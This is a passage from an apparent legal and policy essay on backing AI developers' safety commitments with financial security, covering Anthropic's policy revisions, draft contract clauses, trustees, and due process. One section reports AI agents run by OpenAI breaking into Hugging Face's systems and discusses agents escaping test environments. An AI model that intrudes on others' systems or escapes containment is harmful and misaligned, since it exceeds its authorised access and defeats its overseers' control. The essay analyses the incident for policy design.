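A score of zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such documents, and they have good reasons to be discreet about how they guard their weights. The study could also be too generous, because it excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, and gave credit for good steps even where a company had also done the opposite. Meta got the point for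 protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The average score for watermarking was 92 per cent partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

A trustee therefore can't rely on what a developer happens to publish. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough, and suggest that companies publish a report on their progress, for example after six months. A secured commitment could make the delivery of evidence part of the promise. For example, the developer might have to give the trustee an outside auditor's report on its weight security, in confidence, by 30 June each year. The trustee wouldn't have to find out how the developer stores its weights, because it would only need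 to certify whether the report had arrived by the deadline.

### A promise that the developer can rewrite

Even when a promise is precise, a deposit provides poor security if the developer can change the promise before breaking it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. If a model needed stronger security safeguards than Anthropic could provide, the company would pause training of any comparable or more capable model until those safeguards were in place.

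Version 3.0 dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it cannot yet match. But Anthropic decides whether either condition is met.

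The old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" and had already doubted that the company would pause. They were unhappy about the change at first, but came to think it better to admit the constraint than to keep a commitment that the company wouldn't follow in practice. They also note that Anthropic didn't lower any protections already in place.

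This is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it doesn't help a beneficiary. A company that amends its promise to remove a duty before breaching it never defaults, whether it acts for honest reasons or to avoid a penalty. Under both versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up. No outsider can veto a change. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new text before it took effect, while version 3.0 also allows publication on the same day.

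Smaller amendments can have the same effect. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the next level of evaluations by the time it developed models at the current level. When the company released Claude Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that it might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic had recorded the change in a public marked-up copy of the policy, but nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

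A company can also keep a promise's wording but change how its terms are defined. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, several duties depend on whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in what AI systems can do, not in researchers' productivity. In July, version 3.4 added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. There may be good reasons for both changes, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define. But a developer with money at stake could use the same method to raise a threshold just as its model approached it.

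The simplest remedy is for the parties to attach a dated copy of the commitment, with all its definitions, to their agreement, so that the developer's later changes to its public framework don't affect the security. They should also remove any clause that lets the developer interpret its own promise. Version 2.2 had such a clause, under which the company would follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer wherever the text was unintentionally ambiguous.

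The drawback is that a fixed text can't change as the science advances. Anthropic amended version 3.0 of its policy four times in less than five months, and one amendment made the policy stricter by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the choice of external reviewers. A developer might reasonably refuse to put up money for three years to back tests that could be obsolete in six months. The parties could secure a commitment for a single model, or for a year at a time. They could also allow changes with the trustee's written consent, after a notice period long enough for the trustee to take expert advice. A trustee without technical staff may be tempted to refuse every change, so the agreement might let the evaluator approve a replacement test that it considers at least as demanding.

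A developer may also want to be able to withdraw if its rivals race ahead, which was Anthropic's worry. The security would be worthless if the developer could withdraw on the day it wanted to release a model, so the agreement could require, for example, six months' notice and keep the security in place for any model released in the meantime. The developer could still abandon its promise, but only slowly and publicly.

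### How serious the breach must be

Under US immigration law, a relative may post a bond to guarantee that a foreign visitor will keep to the terms of the visit and leave on time. Until 1967, any violation, however small, was enough to forfeit the bond. Since then, the regulation has required a "substantial violation of the stipulated conditions".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Matter of Kubacsi* (1981) concerned a Polish visitor whose uncle had posted a bond for him. The nephew's permission to stay ended on 6 September 1979, and he left on 28 September. A district director declared the bond breached. On appeal, the uncle said they had both believed the visit could last two months, and he produced a letter from the American vice consul in Poznań confirming that the visa was for a visit that long.

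The regional commissioner applied four factors from a federal court decision of the previous year, *International Fidelity Insurance Company v. Crosland*:

- the extent of the breach, meaning the number of days that the visitor had overstayed;
- whether the breach was intentional or accidental;
- whether the visitor had acted in good faith;
- whether he had taken steps to make amends or to comply.

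The commissioner found that an accidental three-week overstay was not a substantial violation and cancelled the bond, though officials generally treated any unauthorised stay as substantial. A 1975 ruling, *Interim Decision #2344*, explains that the government relaxes the rule of strict performance only when the government benefits from what the other side has done.

That idea fits AI commitments quite well. If a Risk Report arrives a week late, the public still gets nearly all of its value. If an evaluator finishes testing a model a week after its release, the breach is substantial even though the developer has done almost all of the work it promised, because the public has lost the main benefit, which was knowing the results before release.

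The four factors hardly matter for some bonds, because a promise to do one thing on one day leaves little to weigh. In the dispute behind *Buxton R Bailey PC v Wolf* (2021), the government told the person who had posted an immigrant's bond to bring the immigrant to its office in Charlotte, North Carolina, on 7 August 2015. He didn't, and the government issued a breach notice that day, naming the "failure to deliver" as the substantial violation. The full amount became due under the terms of the bond.

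The number of days is also the only one of the four factors that a trustee can count. To assess intention and good faith, the trustee would need to know why the developer acted as it did, and the developer holds most of that evidence. The factors therefore belong in the agreement, where they limit what the trustee may certify, and not in the letter of credit. They would come up again if the developer sued after a draw, since it could argue that the breach was too slight to justify the draw. Good faith should also count for less than it did in Kubacsi, because a company with a large legal department that drafted its own promise has less excuse for misunderstanding it than a visitor has for misreading his permission to stay.

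### A draft clause

The following clause is an illustration for the invented case, and no developer has agreed to anything like it. It leaves out the separate right to draw on the letter of credit if the bank doesn't renew it.

> 1. The Developer's commitments are those in Schedule 1, with the definitions printed there. Later changes to the Developer's published framework do not affect them unless the Trustee agrees in writing.
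> 2. The Developer defaults if it (a) fails to deliver a document listed in Schedule 2 by the due date and the failure is substantial, or (b) releases a Covered Model without a valid Certificate from the Evaluator.
> 3. "Release" means giving anyone outside the Developer access to the model, including as a preview or trial.
> 4. A delay of ten business days or less is not substantial unless it is the third in twelve months. For any other delay, the Trustee must consider its length, whether the Developer intended it, whether the Developer acted in good faith, and what the Developer has done to put it right.
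> 5. The Trustee may draw only after giving notice and waiting for the cure period to end.

Schedule 2 might list an evaluation report every three months, a model card (a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results) on the day of release, and an incident report within 15 days of discovery. The clause contains no words such as "adequate" or "acceptable", because the evaluator judges adequacy when it decides whether to issue a certificate.

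### Late documents

Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 were overdue by three days, which would not have been a default under this clause. The company then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Clause 1 would have kept the three-month deadline in force, so without the trustee's consent the company would soon have been three months late. The trustee would then have had to weigh the company's argument that more time produces better tests, which supports good faith, against the fact that the delay was long and deliberate. The clause doesn't specify which factor should prevail. A sensible trustee would probably have agreed to the longer interval beforehand if the company had asked.

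Suppose that a developer offers a new model to the public on 1 April 2027, labels it "experimental", and publishes the model card on 22 April. Under clause 3, the release date is 1 April, even if the developer argues that the real release comes when it removes the label. The card is fifteen business days late, so the trustee has to weigh the four factors. The trustee may never draw on the security, because the developer can publish the card as soon as it receives the notice, so for late documents the security would mostly speed up publication.

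The clause doesn't make clear whether a developer defaults if it delivers the card on time but leaves out the results of the dangerous-capability tests, because it has still delivered a document called a model card. The schedule could list the required contents, but a developer could still cover each heading in one vague sentence, and the trustee would again have to judge the card's quality.

### The policy change of February 2026

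Suppose that Anthropic had secured version 2.2 of its policy in May 2025, with the full text in Schedule 1. Under the clause, adopting version 3.0 the following February would not have been a default, and Anthropic would still have owed the beneficiary the promises in version 2.2. The beneficiary could have drawn on the security only if Anthropic then trained or released a model in breach of those promises.

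Even then, the trustee might have struggled to identify a default. The clause allows a draw for a missing document or certificate, so breaking the pledge to pause training would not have been a default, even with the pledge in Schedule 1. The parties could add one, such as the developer's failure to deliver a quarterly auditor's statement that no training run has passed the agreed limit. They would also have frozen the footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards because of a competitor, and the company could have relied on it without amending anything. Version 2.2 also left the safeguards for its higher thresholds to a future update, so an evaluator would have had no standard to certify against.

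It is also unclear whether a developer should be in default when it announces that it no longer intends to keep a secured promise. Contract law sometimes treats a plain refusal to perform as a breach before performance is due. But Anthropic's statement that it could not commit to certain measures unilaterally is probably not plain enough to qualify, and in any case the draft clause doesn't list an announcement as a default. Listing it would protect the beneficiary earlier, but it would also punish a developer for being candid about its plans.

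### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face. This is by far the most serious of the cases here, and the one the clause covers worst. The break-in itself is not a default, because the developer in the invented case never promised that no such incident would happen. If the agents used a model already on sale with a valid certificate, the developer did not breach clause 2(b), and if they used a model the developer was still testing internally, there may have been no release.

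The developer could argue that it gave nobody outside the company access to the model, and under the wording of clause 3 it would probably be right. The trustee could reply that a model acting on another company's computers has left the developer's control in the way that matters most. The draft doesn't settle the point, because its definition of release assumes that a person decides to let others use the model.

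The incident report is due within 15 days of discovery. Discovery could mean the day a developer's monitoring system records suspicious traffic, the day an engineer looks at it a week later, or the day the company establishes what happened, perhaps only after the victim complains. The agreement should define it as the earliest date on which any employee or automated alert identified possible access to an outsider's system, even if that produces some unnecessary reports. A developer that reports within 15 days of that date keeps its money.

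This has the awkward result that a developer could lose money over a missing document but not over a break-in. The parties could make any unauthorised access to another company's systems a default, but promises about outcomes bring disputes over cause. A promise about containment would be easier to certify. The developer could promise to run agents with hacking abilities only in test environments that the evaluator has certified as cut off from the internet, and to deliver each certificate before the test begins. The trustee could then draw if the developer ran such a test without a certificate, whether or not the agents escaped. If the evaluator had certified the environment and the agents escaped anyway, there would be no default.

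## Who would hold the security, and who could draw on it

In the invented case, the trustee decides that the developer has defaulted, signs the statement for the bank and receives the $250 million. This combines four jobs that are better kept separate: holding the money or the letter of credit, finding the breach, ordering the draw and receiving the proceeds. Whoever decides whether there was a breach could be biased toward finding one if they keep the money, or toward overlooking one if the developer pays their fees.

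New York already divides enforcement this way. Under the State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives incident reports and can pass them to the attorney general, who must ask a court to impose any penalty.

### Who finds the breach

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a profession suited to this job. The Commerce Department would license private verifiers, which very large developers would have to hire. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It could also refer violations of the verification rules to federal and state attorneys general, but it couldn't fine a developer or halt a model.

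The developer chooses the verifier, which is an obvious weakness. The bill tries to offset this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing the verifier's licence. Commerce would have to revoke it if models the verifier had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risks, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. A verifier would therefore want to put every serious problem in writing, which would help a trustee who needs a document.

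The verifier might still hesitate to sign a document that costs its client $250 million. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, but probably not from a developer's claim that a mistaken finding had caused a wrongful draw. The security agreement would therefore have to limit the verifier's liability for honest mistakes.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would give private verifiers a smaller role. Its blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, separates checking whether a developer follows its framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. Private firms could eventually help with the compliance checks, but only the government would judge adequacy. ARI thinks there is no healthy market in verification yet, so government examiners would do all the work at first.

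A security like the one in the draft clause depends mostly on whether the developer has complied, which a private verifier could determine even on ARI's stricter view. But the evaluator in the invented case also judges whether the safeguards are adequate when it decides whether to issue a certificate. If a statute made the security compulsory, ARI's approach would require the government to judge their adequacy itself.

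### Who orders the draw

A private trustee has no public powers and can do only what the agreement allows, which is enough when a developer posts security voluntarily. The trustee answers to hardly anyone, but this is less of a problem when the developer has chosen the trustee than when a government has imposed one.

A state attorney general has public authority, but New York's act gives that office only the power to sue after a violation. The legislature would have to add the power to demand security in advance and draw on it. An attorney general might also obtain security as part of a settlement. EPA (2015) describes a similar practice under Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated land, in which polluters who settle normally have to provide financial security for the work. EPA relies on a federal statute to require this, whereas an attorney general would need the developer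 to agree.

The Commerce Department would be the natural choice for a national scheme, since the FRONTIER Act would give it the verifiers' reports and the power to issue emergency orders. But the bill would leave the U.S. Attorney General and the states to collect penalties. Commerce would need explicit authority to require the security, act as beneficiary and decide what happens to the money.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office and can fine their developers. The power to fine doesn't include a power to take a deposit beforehand, so compulsory security would probably need new EU legislation.

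A court has the most legitimacy but is the slowest, and it can't act until someone brings a case. It is better placed to decide afterwards whether a draw was justified than to order one.

Injured people are poor candidates to hold the security or draw on it directly. New York's act gives them no right to sue over violations, and a bank can't name the victims of a future accident as beneficiaries of a letter of credit. If several groups of victims could draw, each would want to draw before the others. A trustee acting for all of them would avoid that problem.

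### Why a federal agency can't simply keep the money

If the Commerce Department drew the $250 million, the Miscellaneous Receipts Act would normally prevent it from spending the money on testing models. Section 3302 of title 31 of the U.S. Code (2022) requires an official who receives money "for the Government from any source" to deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable, and within three days unless the Treasury sets a different period. An official who doesn't comply can lose their job.

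The rule protects Congress's control over spending. If agencies could keep what they collected, they could pay for projects that Congress had refused to fund, and they would have a reason to collect more.

An agency can't avoid the rule by having someone else hold the money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, considered such an arrangement in *Maritime Administration* (2002). A contractor replacing garage doors at the U.S. Merchant Marine Academy had caused a fire that did about $1.1 million in damage. The academy worried that any compensation would go to the Treasury, leaving the academy to pay for repairs. Its parent agency, the Maritime Administration, proposed putting such money in an escrow account that would pay for repairs directly. The fire case settled for $730,000, which went to the Treasury, but the agency asked whether it could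 use such an account in future.

GAO said no because the agency would effectively control how the account was spent. The money would therefore belong to the government even though the agency never received it. GAO also cited two of its earlier decisions that are closer to AI safety. In 1983 it had refused to let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission settle cases in return for donations to educational institutions. In 1990 it had stopped the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from letting companies fund nuclear safety research at universities instead of paying penalties.

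There are two ways around the rule. Congress can authorize an agency to keep the money. Or the party that caused the damage can repair it or pay a contractor directly, so that the government receives no funds.

Whether the act applies to an AI developer's security therefore depends largely on who controls the proceeds. If a private trustee draws on a voluntary security and no federal agency directs the spending, the act shouldn't apply. If Commerce is the beneficiary, the money goes to the Treasury. A formally private trust that needs Commerce's approval for every grant falls between these cases, and its organisers should expect a challenge given the 2002 decision. A single sentence in a statute could settle the question. The federal act doesn't cover state agencies, but similar state rules may.

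### Trusts for nuclear plants and polluted land

Nuclear regulation shows how a federal regulator can supervise a trust without owning the money in it. The operator of a nuclear plant must ensure there will be enough money to dismantle it, and can do so by paying into a fund in advance. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says the fund must be separate from the operator's other assets and outside its administrative control, normally with an independent custodian or manager. For stores of spent nuclear fuel, a regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires money paid in advance to be held in a trust, and the NRC must find both the trustee and the trust acceptable.

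Under the NRC's guidance, the trustee can pay ordinary administrative expenses and certain withdrawals that the regulations allow. For anything else, the operator must first give the NRC 30 working days' written notice, and the trustee can't pay if the NRC objects. The trust can name the NRC as a beneficiary, but only to the extent that the Miscellaneous Receipts Act would not apply. According to the guidance, a trust gives more protection in bankruptcy than an escrow account or a certificate of deposit.

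An AI trust could copy most of the design of a nuclear decommissioning trust, including the separate custodian and the regulator's right to object to payments. But an AI trustee would have a harder task, because it must also be willing to take the money away from the developer that deposited it. A nuclear trustee holds money for decommissioning that everyone knows will have to be done, and the regulator's main concern is that the money isn't paid out too early.

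EPA's orders under Superfund are closer in that respect. If EPA can't reach a settlement with a polluter, it can order a cleanup and require security for the cost. As under the hazardous-waste rules, a polluter that chooses a letter of credit must also set up a standby trust. If the polluter doesn't do the work, EPA may notify it and the bank. If the polluter doesn't fix the failure within the time allowed, EPA should tell the bank to pay the trust. The trustee then mainly pays contractors to do the work, or pays the polluter if it resumes the cleanup.

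EPA never receives the money. In its guidance, EPA explains this as a way to make sure the cleanup happens, without mentioning the Miscellaneous Receipts Act. The arrangement still resembles GAO's exception for a party that pays for its own repairs, because the polluter's money goes towards work the polluter owes.

That reasoning is harder to apply to AI. If a developer releases a model without a certificate, it owes the missing evaluation and perhaps some better safeguards. These might cost $10 million, and the other $240 million is there to deter the breach. A federal agency would need permission from Congress to send this remainder anywhere but the Treasury.

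### What to do with the proceeds

An advantage of sending all the money drawn to the Treasury is that neither the trustee nor the evaluator gains from a draw. A federal agency wouldn't gain directly either, but it may decide that it has more urgent work if it has to fight a rich company for months and gets nothing for its own budget.

The money should probably go first to remedial work. The trustee could pay for the missing evaluation and for checks on any customers who had already used the model for something dangerous. The developer would have to cooperate, since nobody can evaluate a model or repair its safeguards without access to it. This differs from Superfund, under which a contractor can clean up a site after the polluter has abandoned it.

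People hurt by a breach have a strong moral claim to the money. The trustee could hold part of the proceeds for a year in case a release caused harm that wasn't apparent at first. But if victims were the only permitted recipients, no one could receive the money from a harmless breach. Lawyers for possible victims would also have a reason to press the trustee to declare a default in doubtful cases.

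Spending forfeited security on safety research is attractive, but it creates a conflict of interest because the field is small. The organisations best able to evaluate frontier models are often those that would apply for the grants. An evaluator that refuses a certificate shouldn't be able to receive part of the $250 million a few months later. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer's annual compliance auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, which would arguably include a right to share in its forfeited security. A private agreement could name the research funder in advance and exclude the evaluator, the trustee and their affiliates from the funder's grants.

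The developer could also get some of the money back if it puts the breach right after the draw. This would give it a reason to withdraw the model even after losing the security. EPA's practice of paying polluters who resume work has a similar effect. But the developer shouldn't get everything back. If it expected to obtain its certificate 60 days after the draw and recover the full $250 million, the breach would cost it only about $1.6 million in lost interest at 4 per cent a year. It would be better to return, say, half the money if the developer withdraws the model within a week, and nothing after a month.

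### A beneficiary that never draws

A security does little to deter a developer that believes nobody will draw on it. A regulator might hesitate to do so because it depends on the developer for information, or because its staff hope to work there. It might also regard the developer as a national champion in competition with China, and not want to take $250 million from it just before a share offering. ARI worries about this kind of capture, and would let private verifiers share the examinations only once their market was strong enough to resist it.

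Regulators can also fail to act for more mundane reasons. GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2005) found that EPA had still not carried out a 1980 instruction from Congress to make businesses that handle hazardous substances show they could pay for cleanups. EPA blamed competing priorities and a lack of funds. The report also found that EPA had done little to enforce the security requirements in existing cleanup agreements and orders. In guidance issued ten years later, EPA called such security a vital part of its enforcement programme, but it was still developing the regulations Congress had asked for in 1980.

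This is evidence that a regulator may neglect to demand security, not that EPA refused to draw on it when a company defaulted. But an AI regulator with a small staff would face the same pressures, and drawing on the security would take more courage than making a routine request for paperwork.

A private trustee has its own reasons to hesitate before drawing on the security. The developer will sue it if it draws wrongly, but perhaps nobody can sue it for failing to draw, because the agreement is meant to protect the general public, who haven't signed it. The trustee may also want to work for other developers, which would matter particularly if it held deposits from several of them. The agreement should therefore name someone, such as a state attorney general or a consumer organisation, who can ask a court to make the trustee do its duty.

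### A beneficiary that draws for political reasons

Conversely, a government could use the security to punish a company it dislikes. An official with sole power to sign the statement of default could take the money first and leave the company to sue.

The US government already has considerable power over AI companies without holding any security. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic said it halted access to two of its commercial models on 12 June 2026 because of US export-control restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The government therefore kept the models off the market for nearly three weeks, apparently without having to prove that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment.

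The News International gives the company's account but not the government's reasons. The reasons may have been good, since export controls exist to keep dangerous technology from foreign adversaries, and officials may have had intelligence they couldn't publish. The episode therefore shows how much discretion the government has, but not that officials used it for political ends. ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI is campaigning for published rules, so it has an interest in making current practice look arbitrary. If ARI is right, though, developers already face most of the political risk that a security would bring.

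A security would still add to that risk. Restrictions can end after three weeks, but money paid to the Treasury may be very hard to recover. A draw is also less visible to customers than a missing product, and an official might find it easier to justify.

Some of the current proposals would restrain the government's power to halt models. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. But that protection probably wouldn't stop a politically motivated draw on the security, since taking money for a broken promise neither restricts the model nor depends on an imminent risk. A law on financial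 security would need its own limits, beyond those the Constitution imposes.

### Two signatures and a duty to draw

One safeguard is to require two signatures. In the invented case, the evaluator would sign a statement that no valid certificate covers the model, and the trustee would state in a signed demand that the developer has released it. The bank would pay only if it received both documents. An official who wanted to punish the developer would need an outside expert to make a false statement.

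Either signatory could then block a justified draw, so the agreement could name a substitute in case the evaluator doesn't answer within ten business days. It could also borrow from the last phase of ARI's plan, in which the developer selects one verifier and the government assigns another. If either verifier could supply the evaluator's statement, the developer couldn't protect itself by choosing a friendly one. The trustee would still have to sign, so a hostile government couldn't draw through its own verifier alone.

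A rule that requires the beneficiary to draw can reduce the risk that it fails to act. The federal rules on underground fuel tanks, reproduced in J. J. Keller (2022), contain one. The regulator "shall require" the bank to pay into the standby trust if the owner hasn't replaced a cancelled security within 60 days and the regulator determines or suspects that a tank has leaked. Because suspicion is enough, the regulator doesn't have to wait for proof while fuel spreads underground. But an official who is reluctant to draw can still avoid it by concluding that there is no reason to suspect a leak.

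The trustee's duty to draw on an AI developer's security should therefore depend on facts that leave the trustee less discretion. It might have to draw within five business days after the cure period ended if the model was still on sale and no certificate had arrived. If it thought a draw would be pointless or unfair, it could decline only with the evaluator's written agreement, and would have to publish its reasons. The draft clause asks the trustee to weigh good faith and other factors when documents are late, so in those cases the duty would begin only once the trustee had found the delay substantial.

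A custodian bank with no decision-making role could hold the letter of credit or deposit, and the proceeds could go to a separate fund with its own trustee. The developer could help choose the evaluator and the trustee at the start, but shouldn't be able to dismiss either while the commitment lasts, except for misconduct or incapacity. Their fees should be the same whether or not the security is drawn on.

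The developer's remaining promises also need security after a draw. J. J. Keller notes that under the tank rules, an owner whose standby trust has fallen below the required amount must top it up or find other security by the anniversary of the instrument that paid out. That could leave a gap of almost a year, in which a frontier developer might release several models. An AI agreement could require new security within 30 days and make failure to provide it a default. If the developer defaulted, the trustee would have nothing left to draw on, so it would have to sue the developer, or a regulator would need the power to stop further releases until the developer provided the new security.

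## Notice, time to cure, and review before the money is taken

Under the draft clause, the trustee draws on the security once the cure period ends, and a developer that thinks the draw was wrong has to sue. The parties could instead agree that the trustee must prove the default to a judge or arbitrator before drawing. The choice affects how well the security deters a breach, who suffers from mistakes, and whether a developer will offer security.

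### Paying first or arguing first

Settling a dispute before taking the money can take many years. In 2018, news reports revealed security breaches in the programmes through which AT&T and Verizon sold their customers' location data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) accused the companies in 2020 and in 2024 ordered penalties of about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon, according to the Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). Both companies paid and then went to court. If they had refused to pay, the Department of Justice would have had until 2029 to sue them. Most AI models become obsolete long before such a case would end.

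Delay alone weakens deterrence only modestly. Suppose a developer sees a 30 per cent chance of winning a two-year dispute over $250 million, and money costs it 10 per cent a year. If it pays only after losing, the expected cost of the breach is about $145 million in today's money. If it pays at once and gets a refund without interest if it wins, the expected cost is about $188 million. The $43 million difference is the cost of doing without $250 million for two years.

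The order of payment probably matters more for bargaining. A developer that still has its money can prolong the case until a trustee with a small legal budget accepts a cheap settlement. If the trustee has already drawn the money, the developer wants a quick decision.

Paying first also means that the developer bears the cost of a mistaken draw, at least until it gets a refund. It will therefore want a smaller sum or a shorter list of defaults, and it may refuse to offer security at all. The agreement can make paying first easier to accept by requiring the trustee to keep the proceeds in a separate account until the developer has had time to challenge the draw. The parties could also have the trustee draw first if a certificate or report is missing, but argue first if the dispute is about whether a report was good enough.

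### Due process when the government draws

The US Constitution forbids federal and state governments to take property without due process of law, but it doesn't always require a hearing beforehand. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that officials did not have to hold an evidentiary hearing before stopping a man's disability benefits. A claimant who won a later hearing received all the missed payments, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*.

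The Court weighed three factors, which Ballotpedia's *Mathews v. Eldridge* quotes in full: the private interest affected; the risk that the procedure leads to a mistake, and how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk; and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

A frontier developer can usually wait for a refund more easily than a disabled worker can. The risk of a mistake is small if the default is a missing certificate, but much larger if an official has to judge a safety argument. The third factor, the government's interest, may favour the developer. Stopping a dangerous model is urgent, but taking money doesn't stop it, so a court might ask why the government couldn't hear the developer first. A written reply takes only a few days and can correct errors. The FCC reduced Verizon's penalty after reading the company's response.

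Courts have been more lenient when the government withholds money under a contract. In *Lujan v. G & G Fire Sprinklers* (2001), a California agency decided that a subcontractor on public works had broken the state's labour code. Without holding a hearing, it told the public bodies in charge of the projects to withhold the wages and penalties. According to FindLaw's summary, the subcontractor challenged this on due process grounds. It lost because it could still sue for the money in state court.

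A federal appeals court later applied that reasoning to TADCO, a contractor for a New York public authority. In the passage FindLaw reproduces, the court held that a four-year delay before an administrative hearing was acceptable because TADCO could have sued for breach of contract. The authority had also withheld money because TADCO had not kept or produced required records. TADCO didn't deny this, so the court thought a hearing about it would have been meaningless. A hearing could be meaningless for the same reason if a developer admits it never delivered a report.

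These cases support a quick draw on contractual security, but they concern money the government had not yet paid. A deposit is money the developer already had, and after a draw on a letter of credit the developer must repay the bank almost immediately. A court could reasonably require more procedure before a draw on either.

### The right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment is a bigger obstacle for a federal agency. It preserves the right to a jury in civil suits over more than twenty dollars. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) couldn't impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the remedy was the most important factor in *Jarkesy*. Civil penalties are meant to punish, and historically such remedies were imposed by courts of law,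 which sat with juries.

AT&T and Verizon relied on *Jarkesy* against the FCC and lost. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the FCC may find a company liable and set a penalty without a jury, because its order doesn't oblige the company to pay. The FCC can't seize the company's assets or obtain a lien on them. If the company refuses to pay, it owes no interest or extra penalty, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. To collect, the government has to prove its case to a jury as if the FCC had never found any facts. The SEC, by contrast, could enforce its penalties immediately, for example by garnishing wages.

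A law could require developers to post security and let the Commerce Department draw on it after the department itself found a default. That scheme would be more like the SEC's penalties than the FCC's, because the department would have the money before a jury heard the case.

The government could argue that it was only enforcing a contract. It could also rely on the exception for "public rights", which covers fields such as immigration, public benefits and foreign commerce. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never fully defined this exception and warned in *Jarkesy* against reading it so broadly that it displaces the general rule. The exception may not extend to AI, so immigration bonds may be a poor precedent. There is no known ruling on a security like this one, but an agency that drew on it before review would be taking a serious legal risk.

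Congress could avoid the risk by allowing a draw only after the government had won before a jury. The security would still ensure that the developer could pay, but the government would lose most of the benefit of quick payment. The agency might also need the Department of Justice to bring the case, and the department could decline. Congress could address this by letting the agency sue on its own.

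A compromise would be to move the money into a neutral account until the trial. But the developer would still lose the use of $250 million before a jury had heard the case, and the Court emphasized that the FCC could not seize assets, which suggests that the compromise might also fail.

The Seventh Amendment doesn't bind the states, so New York would have more freedom, although its own constitution protects jury trials. The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines applies to the states. Courts ask whether a payment that serves at least partly as punishment is grossly disproportionate to the offence. A state would find it hard to defend taking $250 million if a model card was three weeks late, and easier to defend if a developer had published dangerous weights without any safeguards.

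EU law has no civil jury. The European Commission can fine a developer after giving it a chance to respond, and the EU's courts can then cancel or change the fine. In competition cases, the Commission lets a company that appeals provide a bank guarantee instead of paying at once. The company can then have its appeal heard before it pays, and the guarantee protects the Commission if the company runs out of money.

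### Waivers and refunds

A developer can give up some of these rights in advance. American courts generally enforce a company's waiver of notice, a hearing or a jury if the waiver is clear and the company had good lawyers. After *Jarkesy*, some commentators suggested that agencies should let companies choose between an agency hearing and a federal court. A company that chose the agency would waive its right to a jury. The Congressional Research Service thinks the FCC ruling gives this idea some support.

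But the developer must have a real choice about whether to waive a jury. The Supreme Court repeated that the government may not effectively deny constitutional rights by making them too burdensome to exercise. The government's lawyer also conceded that the government "cannot mislead someone into waiving his jury trial rights". The waiver should hold if a developer volunteers a security and agrees to a quick draw. But a court may well refuse to enforce it if a law forbids any release unless the developer provides a security and waives a jury.

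A security agreement should also say when the trustee must return the money, how quickly and with what interest, because a court may not settle a dispute over refunds. AT&T and Verizon argued that the FCC's orders had misled them into paying and that they should get their money back. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) notes that the Court declined to address this. Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, would have ordered refunds. The Court denied a rehearing in Verizon's case on 17 August, according to its docket, *No. 25-567* (2026).

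### The rule against penalties

A private trustee avoids most of the constitutional limits but is still subject to an old rule of contract law. American courts enforce a clause that fixes a sum for breach if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to prove. They generally refuse to enforce a clause meant to frighten the other side into performing, which is largely the purpose of the security in the invented case. The trustee loses nothing when the developer releases a model without a certificate. The public may be exposed to a serious risk, but it isn't a party to the contract.

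Because of the independence principle, the rule wouldn't normally stop the bank from paying. The developer would raise it afterwards, when suing for a refund. The developer probably couldn't waive the rule in advance, since courts treat it as a limit on what parties may agree to.

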